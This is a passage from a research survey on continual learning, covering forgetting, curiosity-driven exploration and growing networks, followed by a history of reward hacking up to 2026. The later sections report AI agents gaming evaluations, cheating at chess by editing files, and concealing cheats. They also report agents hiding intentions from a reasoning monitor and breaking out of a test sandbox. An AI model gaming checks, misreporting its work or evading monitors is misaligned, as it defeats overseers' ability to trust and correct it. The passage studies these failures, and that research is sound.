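Freezing protects the hidden units, but the connections to the outputs remain trainable, and old and new tasks share them just as they share *w*₁ in the two-weight network. Fahlman and Lebiere acknowledged that new examples might alter these connections but wrote that the connections would be "quickly restored if we return to the original problem". Until then the network could fail at its old task. They reported no experiment on incremental learning, so they were guessing how quickly the old skill would return.

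The networks also became deep and densely connected as they grew, because each new unit formed its own layer and received connections from all the earlier units. A network with 1,000 hidden units would have about half a million connections among those units. Fahlman and Lebiere were already looking for ways to limit the depth and the number of connections.

### Rewarding curiosity

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, began studying curiosity because of a practical difficulty in training agents. His *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990) described an agent made of two networks, a controller that chooses actions and a model that predicts what the agent will observe next. The predictions help train the controller by providing an estimate of which changes to its actions would improve the results.

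If both networks learn at once, they can get stuck. The controller may settle on a few poor actions that the model predicts will work best. The model then receives no data about other actions, so its mistakes about them persist and the controller keeps choosing the same few. One remedy is to add some randomness to the actions. Schmidhuber also suggested rewarding the controller for actions that increase the model's knowledge, which would require the model to represent "its own ignorance".

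His first version used the model's error in predicting the agent's observations as the controller's reward, so larger errors brought larger rewards. As the model learned to predict a situation, the reward for returning to it shrank, and the controller moved on to others, an effect Schmidhuber called boredom.

By the following year, Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, had identified a flaw in rewarding prediction error. Some events are random, so an agent can never learn to predict them. Its prediction error there never disappears, and it can keep collecting the reward by staying. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead.

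Suppose an agent can either work a machine with a hidden rule or watch a screen that turns black or white at random. The best prediction for the screen is a 50% chance of white, so the squared error is always 0.25. The agent's squared error in predicting the machine starts at 0.40 and halves with each visit. The two kinds of reward are then as follows.

| Visit | Machine, reward for error | Screen, reward for error | Machine, reward for improvement | Screen, reward for improvement |
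|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error uses the machine once. After that, the screen gives more reward, so the agent watches it forever, although it has learned only half of what it could about the machine. An agent rewarded for improvement keeps using the machine. The total reward it can get from the machine is at most 0.40, the error it started with, so it will eventually do better by finding something else to learn.

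In practice an agent has to estimate its improvement, because a single prediction about something random can be right by luck. Schmidhuber added another network that estimated how large the model's error was likely to be in each situation. It learned slowly, so that lucky and unlucky guesses would average out. The reward at each step was

*r* = *r*(outside) + *C*(before) − *C*(after)

where *r*(outside) is any reward from the environment and *C* is the estimated error, before and after the agent learns from its latest observation. The controller learned to maximize the total of these rewards over time, with later ones counting for less. It could therefore choose an action that taught it nothing immediately if the action led to a place where it could learn.

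Schmidhuber tested the agent in a simulated world of 100 states, in which some reactions were random and others followed rules. He measured the agent's prediction errors only on the reactions that followed rules. These errors fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could improve. He compared it only with random exploration, not with an agent rewarded for error, so the experiment did not measure how much the new reward improved on the old one.

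The reward for improvement also depends on the model retaining what it has learned. If the model forgets how the machine works while learning about something else, its error on the machine rises again, and the agent can earn the same reward again by relearning it. The formula would not penalize this forgetting, because it compares the estimated error before and after learning only for the agent's current situation. An agent with catastrophic forgetting could therefore alternate between two subjects, collecting rewards without making lasting progress in either.

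Schmidhuber expected curiosity to be more useful in more complex environments, where his group was already running experiments. He also thought the principle would help any learning system that has to choose its own training examples. Unlike Simon and Newell in 1957, he did not say when any of this would happen. Nearly twenty years later, Schmidhuber (2010) wrote that the practical versions built so far relied on approximations and fell short of a universal method.

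## Attempted solutions from 1992 to 2024 and what they left unsolved

Researchers kept working on forgetting, curiosity and growth for the next three decades, with much larger networks and faster computers than the founders had. Some of their methods passed difficult tests, in one case years before experts expected it, but none gave a system continual learning, intrinsic drive or architectural growth in the strong sense.

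### Rehearsal

The simplest remedy for forgetting is rehearsal, keeping examples of old tasks and mixing them into training on a new one. In 1995 the psychologist James McClelland and two colleagues argued that the brain does something similar: the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the slower-learning cortex.

Rehearsal works, but it needs more resources with every task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered it impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store of examples grows in proportion to that number. Total training time can grow even faster. If a network repeats all its old training whenever a task arrives, the hundredth task takes 100 times as long as the first, and all 100 tasks together take 5,050 times as long.

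To add a lot of new data, AI companies often discard the old network and train a new one on the old and new data together. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the most common method. For a large language model, it can cost millions of dollars. Retraining prevents forgetting if the developer still has all the data, but it is too slow and expensive for a system that has to learn from each day's work.

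### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, wanted to protect old tasks without storing examples of them. Many different settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so they reasoned that a good solution to a new task probably lies close to the solution to the old one. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, makes it costly to move the weights that mattered most to the old task. After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimizing

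*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + λ/2 · Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

*L*_B is the ordinary loss on task B. For each weight, θᵢ is its current value and θᵢ* is its value at the end of training on task A. Because the difference is squared, moving a weight twice as far quadruples its penalty. *F*ᵢ measures how much the weight mattered to task A, and λ sets how much remembering A counts compared with learning B. The penalty acts like a spring with stiffness *F*ᵢ that pulls each weight back towards its old value.

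*F*ᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which the training program estimates from the slopes it can already calculate. Near the best weights for task A, the Fisher information equals the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the error rises as a weight moves away from its best value.

The two-weight network used above to explain forgetting shows when this works. Suppose both weights start at 1. The old task has inputs of 1 and 0, and the right answer is 1. Only *w*₁ matters to that task, so *F*₂ is 0. The new task has inputs of 1 and 1, and the right answer is 4. Ordinary gradient descent raises both weights to 2, which changes the network's answer to the old task from 1 to 2. With the penalty, *w*₁ stays at 1 and *w*₂ rises to 3, so the network gets both tasks right.

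The method does worse on the pair of tasks used earlier, in which the network first learns that the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, then that the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Both weights mattered equally to the old task. With λ = 1, the network settles at *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 1, and both its answers are wrong by 1. The weights 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but the penalty treats each weight separately, so it discourages lowering *w*₂ even though that would cancel the damage from raising *w*₁. Kirkpatrick and colleagues simplified the penalty this way because tracking how the weights interact would require far more computation.

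The first test of elastic weight consolidation used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each task applied its own random shuffle of the pixels to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors, whereas earlier methods had managed two.

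The second test used games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The team chose ten games at a time from 19 that a standard agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), could learn to play at human level. An agent played them one after another, sometimes returning to an earlier game. Scores for each game ranged from 0, for play no better than random, to 1, for human level or above. With ordinary training, the agent's total for all ten games stayed below 1. The penalty allowed it to learn several games, but it still scored lower in total than a separate network for each game.

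To find the reason, the team added noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise in weights that the method rated as irrelevant lowered the score, so the method was leaving some useful weights unprotected.

The method also requires a signal when one task ends and another begins, because the program calculates *F*ᵢ at each switch. In the digit tests, the researchers supplied the boundaries. In the Atari tests, a separate program recognized the current game from the pixels on the screen, and giving the agent the game's true identity instead improved results only slightly. But Atari games look very different from one another, while an employee's work has no such obvious boundaries, and one email may involve several tasks. Five years later, a review, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021), still described the method as promising and its wider usefulness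 as unresolved.

### Two thousand tasks in a row

Even a network that never forgot could lose its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues tested for this loss of plasticity with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times, then classified 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a lasting fall in accuracy would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

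Networks got up to 88% of the new images right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The team tried many network designs and training settings. These affected when the decline began but rarely prevented it. Some popular techniques, including the training method Adam, made the decline worse.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old kinds, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first, its earlier training made it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. The decline was much worse in a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. It improved for about 3 million training steps and then declined,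 and by 20 million it was failing every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed.

In the failing networks, many units had stopped responding to almost all inputs, and others had become near copies of one another. The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units during training. It estimates each hidden unit's usefulness by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The program keeps a running average of this score, in which each new value counts for 1%.

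Periodically, the program takes the unit with the lowest average and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. This also gives the unit a starting score of zero, so the program protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the program replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates.

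Continual backpropagation prevented the decline in both image experiments. Simpler methods also helped. A penalty that keeps all the weights small let a network keep improving over at least 5,000 of the ImageNet tasks. These results are good evidence that networks of moderate size can avoid losing plasticity. The team could not afford to run the same tests on large language models.

The results provide little evidence about forgetting. On the ImageNet tasks, the team tested each network only on the pair it had just learned, and in the second experiment the network kept training on the old kinds of image. Rich Sutton, who co-wrote the paper, has since founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The method spares the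 most useful units from replacement, which should preserve some old knowledge, but gradient descent can still overwrite their weights.

### Networks that grow

After the cascade-correlation network of 1990, the next well-known growing networks came from simulated evolution. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen developed NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which tests a population of networks on a task and breeds the next generation from those that do best. Random changes adjust weights, add a connection or add a hidden unit. As *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* explains, the first generation has no hidden units, so more complex networks build on simpler ones that already work.

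The usual test was to balance poles on a moving cart. *Evolving NN's through Augmenting Topologies* reports that NEAT solved it 25 times faster than one earlier method of evolving networks and five times faster than another. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Efficient Evolution Of Neural Network Topologies*, also found that NEAT beat the best fixed-structure methods. NEAT showed that evolution could find a suitable structure along with the weights. But the structure grew only between generations, not while an individual network was learning. Evolution also has to test many networks to find one useful change, which is practical for a pole-balancing network but not for one with billions of weights.

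*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced a way to enlarge a trained network without changing its outputs. To widen a layer, the method copies a hidden unit along with its incoming weights and divides the outgoing weights between the two copies. If a unit has an output of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, it contributes 12 to the next unit. Two copies with outgoing weights of 2 contribute 6 each, so the total stays the same. A little random noise then lets the copies learn different things. To deepen a network, the method inserts a layer that at first passes its input on unchanged.

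Unlike cascade-correlation, this method leaves every weight free to change. Chen and colleagues hoped to use it in systems that would learn for years and need larger networks as data accumulated, but in their experiment the task stayed the same and people decided when and where to add units. A small ImageNet classifier grown to standard size reached the same accuracy as a standard network trained from scratch, but sooner. The method attracted little follow-up. Nine years later, *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) identified only one other earlier method of this kind.

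In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) made forgetting impossible by growing the model. They added a new network, called a column, for each task and froze the earlier ones. Each new column received the earlier columns' outputs as extra inputs, so it could use what they had learned without changing them.

Rusu and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning, which continues training the old network on the new task and lets it forget the old one. They measured each method's average performance during training as a percentage of that of a network trained from scratch. On altered versions of the Atari game Pong, a two-column network averaged 209% and fine-tuning 181%. On unrelated Atari games, the figures were 132% and 133%, so the advantage disappeared when the tasks had less in common.

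The drawback is that the network grows with every task, whether or not the task requires it. If each column had a million weights, 100 tasks would take at least 100 million. Rusu and colleagues found that later columns left most of their new capacity unused. Someone also has to specify the current task so that the network can use the right column.

Other researchers automated the design of networks, an approach known as architecture search. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained a network to propose designs for other networks, rewarding it for the accuracy of each design. In 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, hoped this approach would let hundreds of thousands of developers design their own networks within three to five years, which at the time took a specialist with a doctorate. In 2018 Jeff Dean, who led much of Google's AI research, suggested that 100 times more computing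 power might replace expertise in machine learning.

Architecture search produced some excellent image classifiers, but the leading language models of the following years used the transformer, which people had designed. Architecture search also sets the structure before the final training begins, so it is not architectural growth.

Fixed transformers probably prevailed because growth and search had little to add to them. The same basic design worked for text, images and sound, and it kept improving as developers made it larger, so the main decision left was its size. Fixing the size in advance makes it easier to divide the training among thousands of chips. Search requires training many candidates, which takes a lot of computation when the models are large. In the Net2Net experiment, growing a network to a given size saved time but did not make the finished network more accurate. Growth might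 still be useful to a system that kept learning after release, but developers froze their models at release, so they had no need for it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Research on curiosity focused on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a key. An agent pressing buttons at random almost never does all this, so it gets no reward to learn from. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that DQN scored zero after 200 million frames, which is more than five weeks of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second.

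An agent can explore further if it receives a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) based the bonus on an estimate of how often the agent had seen similar situations. After 50 million frames of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with the bonus had visited 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, while one without it had visited two.

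In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues returned to Schmidhuber's first idea, rewarding the agent for errors in its predictions. To keep irrelevant details from distracting the agent, they had it predict only certain features of the next screen. A second network learned these features by predicting which action the agent had taken between two screens, a task that seldom required it to represent things the agent could not affect.

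An agent rewarded for its prediction errors could still get stuck watching something random, as Schmidhuber had found in 1991. His solution, rewarding improvement in prediction, took a lot of computation for large networks. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) changed what the agent had to predict. A network with random weights, which was never trained, turned each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict those numbers. The agent's bonus was the second network's error, which was large for unfamiliar screens and fell as they became familiar. The same screen always produced the same numbers, so there was nothing random to predict.

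With its bonus, the agent averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge after nearly 2 billion frames, or about a year of play. People averaged 4,753. The agent scored 2,497 without a bonus and only 400 with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so it was hard to predict whether a step near a doorway would lead into the next room. The agent rewarded for prediction errors kept going back and forth between two rooms.

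Agents that received only the curiosity bonus, and never saw the game's score, still found more than half the rooms, because they had to pick up keys and open doors to see anything new. But agents that received both rewards repeatedly put themselves in danger once they had collected all the points they could reliably get. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because they had rarely survived such situations before.

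The bonus did not help agents plan ahead. The first level has six doors but only four keys, each of which opens one door. The final room is behind two of the doors, so a player has to leave two easier ones shut and give up the points for opening them. The agent rarely did, and Burda and colleagues wrote that exploration requiring coordinated decisions over long periods was "beyond the reach of our method". On another game, Pitfall!, the agent never found a positive reward. In 2021, *HAC Explore* noted that nobody had shown that the method helped agents explore over long distances when their actions varied continuously, as a robot's do.

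### Agent57 and the forecast for Atari

DeepMind's Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first program to beat a human benchmark on all 57 commonly used Atari games. It had two kinds of curiosity. One rewarded situations that were new in the current game, and the other used Burda and colleagues' method to reward those new in the agent's whole experience.

Games differ in how much exploration they need and how far ahead a player must look. Agent57 therefore learned 32 styles of play, each with its own balance between curiosity and points and its own discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004% of its value, and with 0.9999 it keeps 90%. Looking far ahead was important in Skiing, where the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end. A controller tried the styles and favoured those that earned the most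 points.

Agent57 passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of play, for Skiing. A successor soon learned much faster. On the game Alien, it averaged 41,049 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 averaged 3,094 after a billion, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022).

Experts had expected the Atari result to take longer. In a 2016 survey, 38 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". Their median estimate was 8.8 years, or early 2025 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). DeepMind announced Agent57 in March 2020, less than four years after the survey.

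Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, checked whether Agent57's achievement matched the forecasting question. For at least 49 of the games, the human benchmark came from a professional tester, though the tester had practised each game for only about two hours. Agent57 did not appear to use game-specific knowledge. It played only 57 of the hundreds of Atari 2600 games, but researchers had chosen 50 of those at random from a longer list, so success on those 50 suggests that the method would work on most of the others.

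The survey also asked when the task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. Grace concluded that it had more likely than not become feasible, which would make the experts' estimate about five years too late. In the simpler summary Grace used, the median respondent gave the task only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2021.

The question set no limit on how much an agent could practise. Another question in the same survey asked when AI would beat human novices on half the Atari games after 20 minutes of play, or 72,000 frames. The median answer was 6.6 years, sooner than the median for beating testers on every game. Agent57 did not meet that standard, because it trained on billions of frames. The early Atari result was also not typical of game playing as a whole, where Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on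 Progress in AI"*, judged that progress had been slower than the experts expected.

### Success on one test

Montezuma's Revenge was so popular that researchers often tuned their methods on it. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested whether the gains carried over to other games. They trained the same agent for 200 million frames with different curiosity bonuses, each tuned on Montezuma's Revenge. The 2016 bonus did as well as the newer ones. On five of six games where exploration was difficult, agents with bonuses did no better than an agent that occasionally pressed a random button. On easier games, the bonuses usually lowered the score.

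The comparison was somewhat unfair to Burda and colleagues, who had trained their agent about ten times as long and used other techniques along with the bonus. Still, it suggests that some of the gains credited to curiosity came from better learning algorithms and more practice. Agent57 later did well on all 57 games, but its controller needed each game's score to decide how much curiosity was worthwhile, and someone exploring a new field of science has no such score.

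Work on forgetting relied on similar help, because clear breaks separated the tasks. Nearly nine years after the original experiments, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) retested elastic weight consolidation in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. The method still reduced forgetting and slightly slowed new learning, and the tests still used shuffled and rotated digits.

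## Reward hacking from 1983 to 2026

An agent can learn to score well on the measure used to train or test it without doing what the designers meant that measure to capture. This is called reward hacking, and researchers have reported it for more than forty years, in programs made of hand-written rules, in simulated vehicles and in language models.

### Eurisko, the bicycle and the boat

Eurisko was a program that used heuristics to look for discoveries in fields such as number theory, chip design and a war game about naval fleets. It could also write new heuristics. Each heuristic had a number called its Worth, which was supposed to reflect how much it contributed to good discoveries. Douglas Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that one of the first heuristics the program wrote, H59, quickly reached almost the highest Worth possible. Lenat's team could not see what was so good about H59 until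 they watched it run and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising new conjecture appeared.

This was hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard the team might add. Lenat finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

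Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reproduces the mistake in a numerical example. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every step forward. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. After 101 of these trips, it has earned more than the 100 points for reaching the goal, and it can keep going.

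Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to give such hints safely. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every position *s*, and the bonus for moving from *s* to *s*′ is

*F* = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor. If *γ* is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each step forward, a step forward earns a bonus of 3 and a step back loses 3. A trip that ends where it began therefore earns no bonus. Ng and his colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best.

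Their proof does not show whether the original reward is the right one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted it to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

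Google DeepMind (2020) attributed the boat's behaviour to another badly designed bonus. But the bonus formula could have helped only if someone had first written a reward for finishing the race.

### How the score and the goal come apart

A measure can match the goal well until a system starts optimizing it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that uses more bleach when it cleans more. If its designer notices this and rewards it for using bleach, the robot may pour bleach down the drain.

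Suppose *x* litres of bleach do 10*x* points' worth of cleaning but also *x*² points' worth of waste and damage. The true value is then 10*x* − *x*², but the robot's reward is 10*x*.

| Litres of bleach | Reward | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 12 | 120 | −24 | 144 |

A designer who tests the robot with one litre sees a reward of 10 for work worth 9, and reasonably concludes that the reward is a good measure. Up to five litres, training on the reward also improves the cleaning. Beyond that, each extra litre still adds 10 to the reward but lowers the true value. Because training is based only on the reward, it keeps increasing the number of litres, and the gap between the reward and the true value grows with the square of that number.

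Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that predicts which outputs people will prefer. To track the true score, the researchers used a fixed reward model, which they called gold, in place of human judges. They then trained language models to score well on a different, imperfect reward model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rises roughly in proportion to √*K* and then declines, where *K* measures how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour.

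The curves changed smoothly with the size of the imperfect reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict how high the gold score would get before it fell. Over-optimization was unusually easy to forecast in this case, but only because they had a gold score to measure. With real users, checking the true value requires people to judge the work carefully, which is the effort a reward model is supposed to save.

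In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) examined whether a measure can be imperfect but safe. They call a measure unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that if an agent can behave in any way, including at random, an imperfect measure is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. A constant measure gives every behaviour the same score, so it can't teach anything. The theorem shows that a harmful way to raise the score nearly always exists. It takes experiments to learn whether a particular system will find it, and how often.

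### Predictions without dates

In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues expected reward hacking to "become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". They reasoned that a more complicated system offers more ways to exploit its reward, just as a longer program contains more bugs. They also expected that an agent that had found an easy source of reward would not stop using it. In the simple systems of the time, they wrote, such problems might not occur, or developers might fix them without much harm.

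Later that year, OpenAI was more hopeful about particular remedies, suggesting in its post on the boat that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles. In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* argued that better reward models could in principle prevent an agent from exploiting a mistaken reward. It said that whether this would work in practice was one of the biggest open questions about the approach.

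Neither the expectation in *Concrete Problems* nor OpenAI's hope included a year or a rate, so nobody can score them as Grace scored the Atari forecast. Later results give some support to each. Human feedback removed many obvious mistakes, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that language models trained with it often produced text that received very high scores from the reward model but low ones from human raters.

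A chess experiment gave some support to the pessimists. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they could not beat. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 36% of 123 games. Its successor o3 cheated in 88%, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The models could not win honestly, so these figures may be a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary work.

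### Cheating rates in 2026

Several groups measured cheating across many models in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all its capability tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

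Cheating also makes models look more capable than they are. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Stricter instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more after a warning than before it.

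Cheats are hard to count because a person or another model has to recognize each one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. *Concrete Problems* proposed the same thing ten years earlier, called trip wires, and warned that a capable enough agent might recognize and avoid them.

The widest range of rates comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026. The tracker covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area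 shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
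| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain because the sample is small. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

### Agents that copy a cheat

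Gray Swan reports a single rate for each model, but the same model can cheat far more often in one setting than in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents wrote programs for problems where one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

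Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's program and marked it as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Even before anyone had submitted a program, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that programs passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Single agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members who did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

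Rejecting the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. A warning in the team chat worked better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when the file marked it as accepted.

In networks of 256 agents that each saw six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in these networks cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test.

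One model resisted completely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

### Lower rates and new exploits

The results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra are good evidence that developers can make cheating rare. In Gray Swan's test, the rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, and these companies also make some of the most capable models, so more capable models do not have to cheat more per task. If *Concrete Problems* meant that the rate would keep rising as agents improved, these figures contradict it.

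It may have meant that better agents would find more kinds of exploit, and that expectation has held up better. A test can count only the cheats its designers thought to look for. Training against known cheats can also teach a model to hide them. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded agents for passing a monitor that read their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped writing down that they intended to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of its environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to stay isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

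Developers can probably keep lowering the rate of familiar cheats, but a low rate in today's tests is weaker evidence about how a more capable model will behave. Even a low rate can also make cheating likely over many tasks. If real work contained loopholes as often as Gray Swan's scenarios do, an agent with a cheating rate of 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent tasks (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰).

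### Systems that learn from accepted work

A system that learns after release may learn from a cheat that nobody catches, because the cheat produces the same training signal as a real success. In a model with frozen weights, a cheat on one task need not affect the next.

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts. Its cheats always pass the checks, while its honest attempts pass half the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 cheats and 4,950 honest attempts pass. If the developer trains the model to imitate the attempts that passed, about 2% of its next attempts will be cheats. The ratio of cheats to honest work doubles with every update, so after seven updates cheats make up 56% of attempts. At Cursor's fastest pace of one new version every five hours, seven updates would take about a day and a half. Cursor tests each version before release, which gives it a chance to notice the cheating.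 A system that changed its own weights continuously would have no pause for testing between updates.

Faisal reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

Systems that learn by saving notes may carry over less cheating from one problem to the next. When Vaid's agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. But Vaid tested only a single handover, and leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a shared memory or a training set.

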